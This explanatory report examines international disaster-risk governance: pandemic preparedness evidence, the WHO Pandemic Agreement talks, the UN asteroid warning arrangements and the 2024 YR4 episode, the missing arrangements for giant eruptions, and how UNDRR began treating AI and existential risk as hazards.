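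Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, for 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died at the American rate. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and deaths was 0.11, close to zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths and accounted for about 15 per cent of the differences between countries.

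This is the best evidence in the index's favour, but it has a serious weakness, because the result disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. The team argues that the other estimates rely too heavily on officially reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. However, IHME estimated deaths in countries without good records partly from the quality of their health care. The index measures something similar, so part of the link may come from IHME's model. The team also included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's creators, as a notice from the GHS Index states. That is no reason to dismiss the work, particularly as the team published the unfavourable result.

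Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME data but reached the opposite conclusion. They adjusted infection and fatality rates in 177 countries for factors such as age, altitude and income, then tested what could explain the remaining differences. Twelve preparedness measures had no meaningful link to either rate, but higher trust was linked to lower infection rates. The team estimated that there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as people in Denmark do, and 13 per cent fewer if they had trusted their governments that much. Both estimates rest on the assumption that trust reduces infections, which a comparison between countries can't establish.

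The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoided modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the team separated advanced from emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Most of the pattern arose because richer countries had both higher scores and fewer excess deaths. The two groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

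I think these results mostly show that the scores work as a measure of how rich and well governed a country is.

Government effectiveness was the strongest correlate in the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues (−0.60), while having exercised a response plan was only weakly correlated (−0.12).

One of the index's indicators bears directly on the Sendai Framework because it partly scores whether a country has included pandemics in its disaster risk reduction strategy. Its correlation with age-adjusted deaths was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test because the indicator also covers routine reporting to the WHO, but it gives no sign that including pandemics in the strategy saved lives.

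### A louder alarm

Governments have tried to repair the system in two ways. First, they amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one when a communicable disease is spreading widely between countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. The disease must also require a coordinated international response involving all parts of government.

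The new level fixes a gap in the Regulations, which previously did not define a pandemic. In February 2020, many governments did not realize that the WHO had already issued its highest alert, and they kept pressing it to use the word "pandemic". The new level can also apply before the worst has happened, because a high risk is enough.

The amendments provide for a stronger alert, but not an earlier one. The Director-General must still consult a committee first, and the recommendations that follow remain only advice. A government that wanted to wait and see in February 2020 could do the same under the amended Regulations. The United States and Italy rejected the amendments in July 2025 and will not be bound by them.

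### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The second repair is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025 and WHO describes as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The agreement covers prevention, research and the supply of medical products. Its text explicitly denies WHO the power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

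The agreement is not in force, and countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The idea is that countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that use them would aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations.

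Negotiators have failed to agree on the terms since July 2025 and missed their original deadline of May 2026. African countries want access and benefits to be on an equal footing. They have proposed that pathogen samples and data stay with countries or regions (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the country and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Most of the regional blocs that spoke at the September 2026 round demanded contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That month the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement.

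Both sides can point to COVID-19. Scientists designed one of the first vaccines within two days of the virus's sequence becoming public, and requiring each company to sign contracts first might have delayed that. But fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, so their governments have good reason to doubt that sharing first and relying on goodwill later will work.

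In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing basic terms, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After the November round, governments restated their aim of finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

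After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later. Argentina has also left the WHO. The American absence matters most because the benefit-sharing system depends on manufacturers taking part, and some of the largest vaccine manufacturers are based in the United States.

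### Did governments fail to foresee the pandemic or fail to act?

The usual verdict on COVID-19 is that the warnings were good and governments ignored them, and a lot of evidence supports it. Between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports, and governments never carried out most of their recommendations. From 30 January 2020, governments also had an official alarm and a published genome, and could see a city of 11 million people in lockdown, so better forecasts would have added little.

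South Korea is the clearest comparison. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 185 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. By the end of April about 250 people had died in South Korea and about 28,000 in Italy, which has a slightly larger population. Italy's population is older, but age cannot explain a hundredfold difference. South Korea had prepared for another epidemic because of MERS, though its forecast in January was no better than Italy's.

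Still, foresight failed in important ways. Planners in many rich countries expected influenza. Britain's 2017 risk register estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza would likely kill up to 100 people, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 there. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so officials who hesitated in February 2020 were partly following the plan.

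Information was also scarce in early January, which was a separate problem from poor foresight or inaction. Outsiders did not know until 20 January that the virus spread between people. Nobody knew how often people without symptoms passed it on. Faster disclosure by China would have helped more than any amount of planning.

The claim that governments mainly failed to act therefore fits the years before the pandemic and February 2020. It fits January less well, and it doesn't account for how a wrong forecast can make waiting look reasonable. TEPCO's managers at Fukushima similarly waited partly because they believed the lower estimates.

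The panel went further and concluded that the pandemic was preventable. Harvard University's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the panel based this conclusion on the low death tolls in countries that acted immediately after the declaration. This is good evidence that early action saves lives within a country, but weaker evidence that the world could have stopped the virus. Several of the successful countries were islands or had recent experience of SARS or MERS, and containing the virus everywhere would have required almost every government to succeed at once. Early action reliably gave countries more time, which mattered a great deal because vaccines arrived within a year.

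## Why does the UN have working arrangements for asteroids but not for giant eruptions?

Astronomers can sometimes forecast an asteroid impact to the day, years ahead, and NASA pays for most of the search. Nobody can forecast a giant volcanic eruption years ahead, and no agency has taken responsibility for its worldwide effects. This is most of the reason the UN has a warning procedure for asteroids but not for giant eruptions, even though the eruptions are more common.

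The asteroid procedure also avoids the kind of committee debate that delayed the WHO's COVID-19 alarm, because experts agreed in advance on the thresholds for issuing a warning.

### How the outer space committee took up asteroids

Asteroids fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework, which covers infrequent natural hazards, but the work on them began outside it. According to Space.com's *Asteroid Impact Threat*, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, a forum of about 100 governments that meets in Vienna, had an expert team on near-Earth objects from 2001. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In 2008 an association of astronauts proposed international groups to warn of impacts and plan missions to prevent them.

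One of the committee's working groups was in Vienna finishing its recommendations on 15 February 2013, when an undetected asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, many of them cut by glass while looking out of windows. The explosion probably made the recommendations easier to adopt, but scientists and diplomats had already spent twelve years on them. The full committee endorsed them in June 2013, the General Assembly welcomed them that December, and two new bodies started work in 2014.

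NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories, space institutions and individual astronomers that tracks asteroids, pools measurements and warns governments. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which national space agencies work out options for studying or deflecting a threatening asteroid. By October 2025 IAWN had 81 members and SMPAG had 20, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

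The UN's part is small. Its Office for Outer Space Affairs acts as SMPAG's secretariat and passes warnings to member states. Camacho-Lara, who helped found both bodies, points out that observatories pay their own costs. This keeps the arrangements cheap but leaves gaps. Funding for the coordinator of SMPAG's legal working group ran out in August 2024, and SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records the chair asking members to help.

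### What triggers a warning?

The chairs of the two bodies set out their agreed thresholds in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

| Step | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

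They described 1 per cent as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. They also thought that officials could understand the number, and that an occasional warning would show that the network was functioning. The 20-metre limit came from Chelyabinsk, where a slightly smaller object had done surprising damage. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than ground preparation because a spacecraft takes years to build and more years to reach the asteroid.

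TEPCO and its regulator had no rule like this at Fukushima.

Most warnings issued at a 1 per cent chance of impact will be false alarms. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) gives about 5,000 years as the average time between impacts by asteroids around 60 metres across. If 1 in every 100 asteroids that reach a 1 per cent chance goes on to hit, a warning about an asteroid of that size should come about once every 50 years.

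Asteroids of 10 metres, the smallest that trigger a warning, strike about once a decade. By the same arithmetic, a search that found all of them well in advance would produce about ten warnings a year. No telescope today comes close to finding them all, but two new observatories should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. IAWN may eventually have to raise the minimum size for a warning if it wants governments to keep reading its warnings.

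### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds met their first real case in January 2025. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, reconstructed the events for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails:

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A NASA-funded telescope in Chile finds the asteroid, two days after its closest approach |
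| 21 January 2025 | 0.5–1% | Three orbit centres, in the United States, at ESA and in Italy, get different results |
| 27 January | 1% | All three centres agree that the chance has passed 1 per cent |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA informs its leadership and the US disaster agency |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warns the UN space office and SMPAG |
| 30 January | – | The UN space office informs all member states |
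| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues the all-clear |

The warning reached every government three days after the asteroid crossed the threshold. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and that blast damage could extend 50 kilometres. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, it was the first asteroid to meet the criteria.

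People still used judgement to decide when to issue the warning, although the trigger looks automatic. The three centres weighted the telescope data differently, so their staff met in the week before the warning to compare methods. They accepted small differences but agreed, in Farnocchia's words, that "1% should be crossed at the same time". This was sensible, because governments would have been confused if ESA had warned them while NASA had not.

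### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

Many journalists asked why the estimated chance of an impact kept changing. Suppose measurements place the asteroid somewhere on a line 1 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line, so the chance of an impact is 12,700 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1.3 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 per cent. If further measurements shorten the line to 200,000 kilometres and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

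The asteroid's path never changed. Astronomers should see the estimated chance of impact rise early on whether an asteroid will hit or narrowly miss. In mid-January Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, simulated future observations and gave a 70 per cent chance that the estimate would pass the 1 per cent threshold. This let NASA's managers prepare in advance.

### Was it right to wait?

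2024 YR4 had probably reached the thresholds for mission planning. The chance of impact was above 1 per cent, the possible impact date was less than eight years away, and the middle of the estimated size range was above 50 metres. On 31 January SMPAG considered this and decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May. Borzych notes that the thresholds are non-binding guidance.

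Waiting was reasonable because further measurements were likely to settle the question, and an asteroid does not become more dangerous during three months of observation. The delay only uses up time for a response, whereas infections multiplied while governments waited in February 2020. IAWN also planned for the possibility that the measurements would not settle the question. It would have issued another notice if the chance of impact had passed 10 per cent, or if it had still been above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025).

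The second outcome would have been very awkward because nobody on the ground could have seen the asteroid again until June 2028. That would have left four and a half years to decide on a mission, build it and reach the target. One theoretical plan was to launch a reconnaissance spacecraft in December 2025, but Brent Barbee, the NASA engineer who led the analysis, said that no one could currently build one that quickly.

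The episode also exposed some weak points in the warning side:

- Radar could probably have settled the matter in the first days, but the asteroid moved out of range before the astronomers who run the radar learned of the risk. The large radar telescope at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, could still have reached it, but that telescope had collapsed in 2020.
- In January wildfires forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to close and shut down its servers. Farnocchia continued the calculations from his home in Idaho, which Borzych calls "critical but singular support".
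- A newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact zone so that it covered several countries that were not at risk, and smaller papers copied it.

Emergency agencies had very little to do, because the chance of impact never came near the 10 per cent that triggers preparation on the ground. The network's planners want to test that preparation next. They have suggested a scenario above 10 per cent for an exercise at a conference in Montreal in May 2027, so that emergency services have to take part (IAWN, 2026).

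### The Moon

The all-clear applied only to the Earth. As astronomers refined the orbit, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day rose to 4.3 per cent. An impact there could throw up debris that would endanger astronauts and spacecraft, but neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had a mandate to monitor lunar impacts. Barbee (2025) examined possible missions anyway and found that deflecting the asteroid looked impractical. The best reconnaissance missions would have had to launch in late 2028.

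The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when no other telescope could see it. From these data, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. Webb had also narrowed the size estimate to about 60 metres, which supports treating the asteroid as large enough for a mission under the thresholds.

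### Could anyone stop an asteroid?

NASA has shown that it can move a small asteroid. On 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which weighed less than 600 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Rock flying off the surface added to the push, making it between two and five times as strong as the spacecraft's impact alone.

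A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. If the push changes the asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre a second, that change alone would put it about 3,150 kilometres from where it would have been after ten years. The push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, which roughly triples the distance to about 9,500 kilometres, more than the Earth's radius. With one year's notice, the same push would move it less than 1,000 kilometres.

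DART's method would not work on the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid 3 kilometres wide is about 20 times as wide as Dimorphos and therefore about 8,000 times as heavy, so the same spacecraft would barely affect it. A nuclear explosion is the main alternative, and as of October 2025 SMPAG was still compiling the literature on that option. SMPAG's plan for responding to a credible threat was also still a draft. No deflection spacecraft is ready to launch, and respondents to one UN survey ranked space events as the risk the world is least prepared for.

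It is also unclear who would decide to launch. SMPAG can only make recommendations, and Camacho-Lara thinks there may never be a clearly defined process for deciding, because so many groups and nations would be involved.

The search for near-Earth asteroids has done more than any spacecraft to reduce the danger from the largest ones. Astronomers have found more than 95 per cent of those over a kilometre wide, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

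### What exists for large eruptions?

The chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater is about 1 in 6 per century. The volcano researchers Cassidy and Mani consider large eruptions hundreds of times more likely than asteroid and comet impacts of comparable effect. Yet Stauffer and colleagues found no global fund dedicated to preparing for extreme eruptions. They also surveyed specialists on which of UNDRR's 302 listed hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and the top ten included volcanic gases but not asteroids.

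International arrangements for volcanoes do exist, and the best one belongs to the UN system. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into ash from an Indonesian volcano and lost all four engines, and in 1989 a KLM aircraft lost all its engines in ash over Alaska. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, then arranged for nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres to track ash worldwide and tell airlines where it is going. National weather services run most of them.

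National governments are responsible for warning people who live near volcanoes, and these warnings can work very well. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, began showing signs of activity in early April 1991, and by the time it erupted violently on 15 June, tens of thousands of people had left on the advice of Philippine and American scientists. The Americans came from a programme that the United States created after a volcano killed about 23,000 people in Colombia in 1985. But monitoring is patchy. According to Cassidy and Mani, only about a quarter of eruptions since 1950 had even one instrument such as a seismometer on the ground.

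Neither the ash centres nor the observatories deal with the main danger from a magnitude 7 eruption, which is the loss of harvests on other continents. The closest arrangement is the Agricultural Market Information System, which the G20 created in 2011 to share data on grain stocks and consult when prices jump. It was a response to ordinary food crises and has no plan for several years of weak sunlight. No UN body has the job of deciding what governments should do if a volcano cools the planet, and no government has agreed to keep exporting food if one does.

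### Which explanations hold up?

One explanation is that scientists can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth, but cannot make a similar forecast for a particular volcano. They do have a usable estimate for eruptions as a class. Gravity determines where an asteroid will be in 2032, but a volcano may give only weeks or months of warning, and its behaviour beforehand does not reliably show how large the eruption will be. Researchers know from sulphur in polar ice about the eruption that cooled the planet in 1809, but they have not identified the volcano.

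Giant eruptions are harder to predict than asteroid impacts, but that rules out only triggers that depend on a forecast. After an eruption, satellites can measure the sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere within days, and the worst cooling usually comes about a year later. Pinatubo released 15 to 20 million tonnes and Tambora, in 1815, probably more than 50 million. Governments could therefore agree that a release above, say, 30 million tonnes would set off consultations on food stocks and exports.

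Industry lobbying doesn't explain the difference, because no industry profits from either asteroids or eruptions, though it matters for man-made hazards such as AI. False alarms may be a better explanation, since they can be much more disruptive for volcanoes. The 2024 YR4 alarm took up telescope time and kept some astronomers busy over the holidays. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for months, and the large eruption they feared did not happen. Governments therefore have good reason to be cautious about volcano warnings. However, a trigger based on sulphur would not have this problem, because the eruption would already have happened.

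The number of actors explains part of the difference. A few telescopes find most asteroids, and only a handful of agencies could launch a deflection mission. Volcanoes are spread across dozens of countries, and each country controls access to its own. But the nine ash centres cover all of them, and in a food shortage the most important actors would be the few countries that export most of the world's grain.

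The low cost of IAWN and SMPAG does not explain well why giant eruptions have no equivalent, because a committee on large eruptions would also be cheap. IAWN and SMPAG are cheap because other institutions pay for the telescopes and spacecraft. NASA's DART mission alone cost more than $300 million. Preparing the food supply for a giant eruption would be expensive, and far more than a space agency could take on by itself.

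Another difference is that people can prevent an asteroid impact, whereas nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Prevention gives space agencies an exciting task and probably helps with funding. But it cannot be essential to a working arrangement. The ash centres don't prevent eruptions, and they succeed because pilots can fly around the ash.

The explanation that fits best is that work on asteroids had a champion with a budget. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and the US Congress pressed NASA to find out what might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. Its yearly spending on planetary defence grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019, and the UN bodies depend on the work this money paid for. The volcanic ash centres also had a champion, because airlines had nearly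 lost two aircraft and the aviation agency already had authority over air travel.

Some researchers concerned about large eruptions have founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, to press for preparation, but no agency's job includes the worldwide consequences. Farm ministries, weather services and geological surveys are each responsible for part of the problem. A forecast with a date would make it easier to persuade one of them to lead, but the ash centres are evidence that a champion can get a volcano arrangement working without such a forecast.

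Relying on a champion is also risky. The American programme that helped at Pinatubo received much of its money from the US Agency for International Development, which the government closed in July 2025.

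## How did existential risk and AI enter the UN's disaster risk work?

Existential risk and AI entered the UN's disaster risk work through research reports, mostly from 2023, rather than through a decision by governments. The Simon Institute advocated for the subject, as NASA had for asteroids, but it is a think tank with far less money and authority.

### A list of hazards without AI

The Sendai Framework covers almost every kind of hazard, but in 2015 nobody had a standard list of them. In May 2019 UNDRR and the International Science Council, which represents scientific academies and unions, set up a working group to write one. By 2021 the group had produced 302 hazard profiles, none of them for AI. Each profile gave a definition, typical causes and effects, and ways to manage the risk.

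A hazard without a profile is easier to leave out of a national plan. Officials in the Maldives matched local terms to the list while preparing their strategy for 2024 to 2030, and UNDRR takes the hazard names in the Sendai Framework's online monitor from it.

About 330 authors and reviewers then worked on an update, which reduced the total from 302 to 281, mainly by merging overlapping entries, such as four separate ones for tsunamis. UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a preliminary version that still awaited corrections, gives the new total as 282, but its annex has 281 entries. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) gives 281, which matches the sum of its eight groups.

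None of the 281 entries has AI in its name. The closest are seven cyber hazards: malware, data breaches, denial of service, cyberbullying, phishing, attacks through suppliers, and "advanced persistent threats" (long, hidden intrusions). The 2021 list had ten cyber entries, including misconfigured software, incompatible systems and outages, which no longer have their own entries. Most of the current seven involve deliberate wrongdoing, so an accident with an AI system fits the list less well than it did in 2021.

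A government could still record an AI accident by its effects. If an AI system shut down a power grid, the entry would be "power outage", and a pathogen designed with AI would count as a biological agent. The record would not show that AI was involved, and there is no obvious entry for loss of control over an AI system.

The rules for the list probably explain the gap. The original working group admitted a hazard only if it met three tests:

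- It could affect a community.
- It had a measurable extent in space and time.
- People had some means of preventing it or responding to it.

The second test is hard to apply to AI, because the same system can run in many countries at once. But the group can't have applied it very strictly, since financial shocks and antimicrobial resistance are on the list.

The group's more important rule was probably to exclude complex human activities and the underlying drivers of risk. Climate change is missing for that reason, but its main effects, such as heatwaves and sea level rise, have their own entries. Nobody has written similar entries for the effects of AI.

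The chemistry team also gave particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. Ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded in Beirut, was included because of its record of explosions. By that standard, a hazard with no record would be hard to include.

### The thematic study of 2023

The request for work on extreme risks came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, he wrote that technological change, climate change and animal-borne diseases had made extreme and even existential risks likely on several fronts, and he called for an effort to define and identify them better.

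One response was UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page submission to the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, with Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute as lead author. The study covers biotechnology and AI, and argues that technological development is making a worst case at global scale more likely. It adds that people sometimes misuse new technologies, which also cause accidents and unintended effects, and that rapid technological change makes it harder for those who govern risk to keep up. According to the study, the risks of emerging technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but "that is no longer the case".

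UNDRR also states in the study that existential risk and technological hazards fall within the Sendai Framework's scope. This is correct for an AI accident or an escaped pathogen, but not for nuclear war.

The study's main proposal is "risk-informed development", in which governments and investors would consider a technology's dangers when they decide what to build, instead of dealing with the damage afterwards. IRDR similarly calls reactive governance "the core vulnerability", because regulation develops more slowly than data about risks and much more slowly than technology. It also suggests that AI could pose a less familiar danger by changing how societies use knowledge and spread information, which could become an existential risk if governance fails.

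UNDRR's warnings about misuse reached some national institutions. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, repeats UNDRR's points that cheaper genetic engineering has made it easier to create new pathogens, and that AI can make it harder to tell what is happening in a conflict, which can lead to rash decisions.

### Which hazards did experts think could escalate?

*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, published later in 2023, examined which of the 302 hazards could set off cascades that end in a global or existential catastrophe. Stauffer and six colleagues reviewed the literature, held two online consultations with experts and surveyed specialists in groups linked to UNDRR. They used 254 of the survey responses.

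They ranked the hazards by how far respondents agreed:

agreement = (number who said the hazard could escalate) ÷ (number who said it could or could not)

All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said that it could escalate, so its agreement was 100 per cent. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, which gives 49 per cent. Stauffer and colleagues dropped hazards with fewer than five responses and reported the ten with the highest agreement, in no order of importance:

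| Hazard | How it could escalate |
|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Years of weak sunlight and poor harvests |
| Deadly pandemics | Rapid spread, overloaded hospitals, social unrest |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Outbreaks that existing drugs cannot treat |
| Harmful algal blooms | Dead zones in the sea, toxic seafood, loss of farmed fish |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Soot that blocks sunlight and causes famine |
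| Radiation agents | Contamination of thousands of square kilometres |
| Infrastructure disruption | Network failures that spread to power and fuel supplies |
| Hazards related to the Internet of things | Cyberattacks through connected devices on hospitals, banks and energy systems |
| International armed conflict | More countries joining the war, possible use of nuclear weapons |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Failing environmental institutions, overuse of resources, further instability |

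Three of the ten are consequences of war, which the Sendai Framework excludes. Another, the Internet of things, no longer has a separate profile in the 2025 update.

Respondents also said the list was missing two important drivers, climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues think the list omitted them because each covers many hazards at once or is still emerging. They describe climate change as an amplifier that worsens existing hazards such as storms and food shortages. They call AI a "transformative process" that can worsen hazards, exposure and vulnerability in every sector, and also treat it as an existential risk in its own right.

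### How much weight can the survey bear?

The agreement score does not measure how likely a hazard is to escalate or how bad the result would be. More people said that flash floods could escalate than said so of armed conflict, but flash floods scored half as high because many others doubted it. A hazard would score 100 per cent if only five specialists rated it and all of them thought it barely capable of escalating.

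Small samples make this worse. If experts were evenly split on a hazard and five of them, chosen at random, answered, the chance that all five would say yes is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the same were true of all 302 hazards, about nine would reach 100 per cent by luck. The result for armed conflict is much firmer, because 26 unanimous answers would be unlikely unless at least 89 per cent of experts agreed. With five unanimous answers, the share who agree could be as low as 55 per cent.

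Algal blooms ranked in the top ten, which suggests that some respondents had smaller disasters in mind. Blooms can ruin fisheries and make people ill, but Stauffer and colleagues describe no way for a bloom to kill 800 million people, which is their threshold for a global catastrophe. Antimicrobial resistance is more serious and was associated with an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019. At that rate it would take about 160 years to reach 800 million, so it counts as a global catastrophe only if it becomes much worse or if the definition has no time limit.

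The respondents came from UNDRR's own networks, so they probably knew more about floods, earthquakes and disease than about AI. Their view that AI was missing is evidence that disaster specialists take it seriously, but it is not an expert estimate of the danger. Stauffer and colleagues also do not report how many respondents said AI was missing.

The Simon Institute paid for the survey, and two of the seven authors worked there. Two more worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both organisations exist to study or reduce risks of this kind, so these four had an interest in finding that the UN should give such risks more attention. They found the match between the survey and the academic literature somewhat reassuring, but that literature includes several of their own papers.

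However, the results don't look as if anyone steered them towards a conclusion. Few existential risk researchers would choose algal blooms, and the top ten left out asteroids, one of the field's standard examples. The question itself is a more likely source of bias, since asking people which hazards could end in catastrophe may make them readier to name one.

### Ten shared characteristics

Stauffer and colleagues did not want governments to write a separate plan for each of the ten hazards. They looked for characteristics that the hazards have in common, so that governments could also prepare for dangers nobody has listed yet. They then matched each characteristic to a weakness in the way governments and international bodies manage risk, with a past disaster as an illustration:

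| Characteristic | Weakness in governance | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
| Global scope | Limited geographical reach | COVID-19 |
| Rapid cascades across sectors | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Irreversible changes to society and the economy | Rigid systems | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
| Ability to bypass response capacity | Overwhelmed services | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
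| Erosion of trust | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Poor handling of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Unclear responsibilities | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Technological origins | Rules that lag behind technology | Bird flu research, 2011 |
| Emergence from new development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl, 1986 |

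The bird flu case is the closest to advanced AI. Two research groups altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread more easily among mammals, and serious debate about whether such work was safe enough began only afterward. No outbreak followed. As with AI, researchers created the hazard themselves, and governments had no settled rules for it.

Some of the other matches are weaker. Stauffer and colleagues use Fukushima to illustrate poor coordination, but its most important lesson was about uncertainty, because the plant's operator had an alarming estimate and didn't act on it.

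Some of the "shared" characteristics also don't apply to every catastrophe. A giant volcanic eruption does not grow exponentially, originate in technology or emerge from new development. Two other characteristics, global scope and the ability to bypass response capacity, follow from the definition of a global catastrophe as a disaster beyond collective control. The list is still useful as a set of questions to ask about an unfamiliar hazard, but it cannot be used to predict that the next catastrophe will have these characteristics.

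Stauffer and colleagues recommend that governments look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop a disaster as it grows, and build them into existing contingency plans. They name no such action for AI, but they call for standards and more work on four technical problems: specifying what a system should do, making it reliable in unfamiliar conditions, monitoring it, and understanding how it reaches its results. For biological risks, they suggest stronger health systems to keep outbreaks from escalating.

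Their most awkward advice for a disaster agency is that central parts of government should probably handle these risks, because emergency and disaster authorities already have enough to do. They also argue that preparing for realistic worst cases makes a country more resilient to all disasters. This is true of hospitals and food reserves, but less true of specialised measures such as a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids, which would not help with floods.

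### Should governments start from the hazard or from vulnerability?

By the 1990s, disaster specialists had shifted their focus to vulnerability, but researchers on existential risk mostly started from hazards, and some still do. UNDRR's reports brought the two groups together, and their disagreement affects what governments would do about AI.

In their background review for the 2023 report, Sundaram and Mani trace the hazard-centred approach to the physicists who worked on nuclear weapons and feared the results. Those physicists and their successors typically started with one event and followed its effects, for example from nuclear war to fires, to soot in the upper atmosphere, to famine. Toby Ord's probability estimates belong to this tradition. Critics object that such estimates leave out how a pandemic, say, would kill everyone, and what else would have to fail for that to happen.

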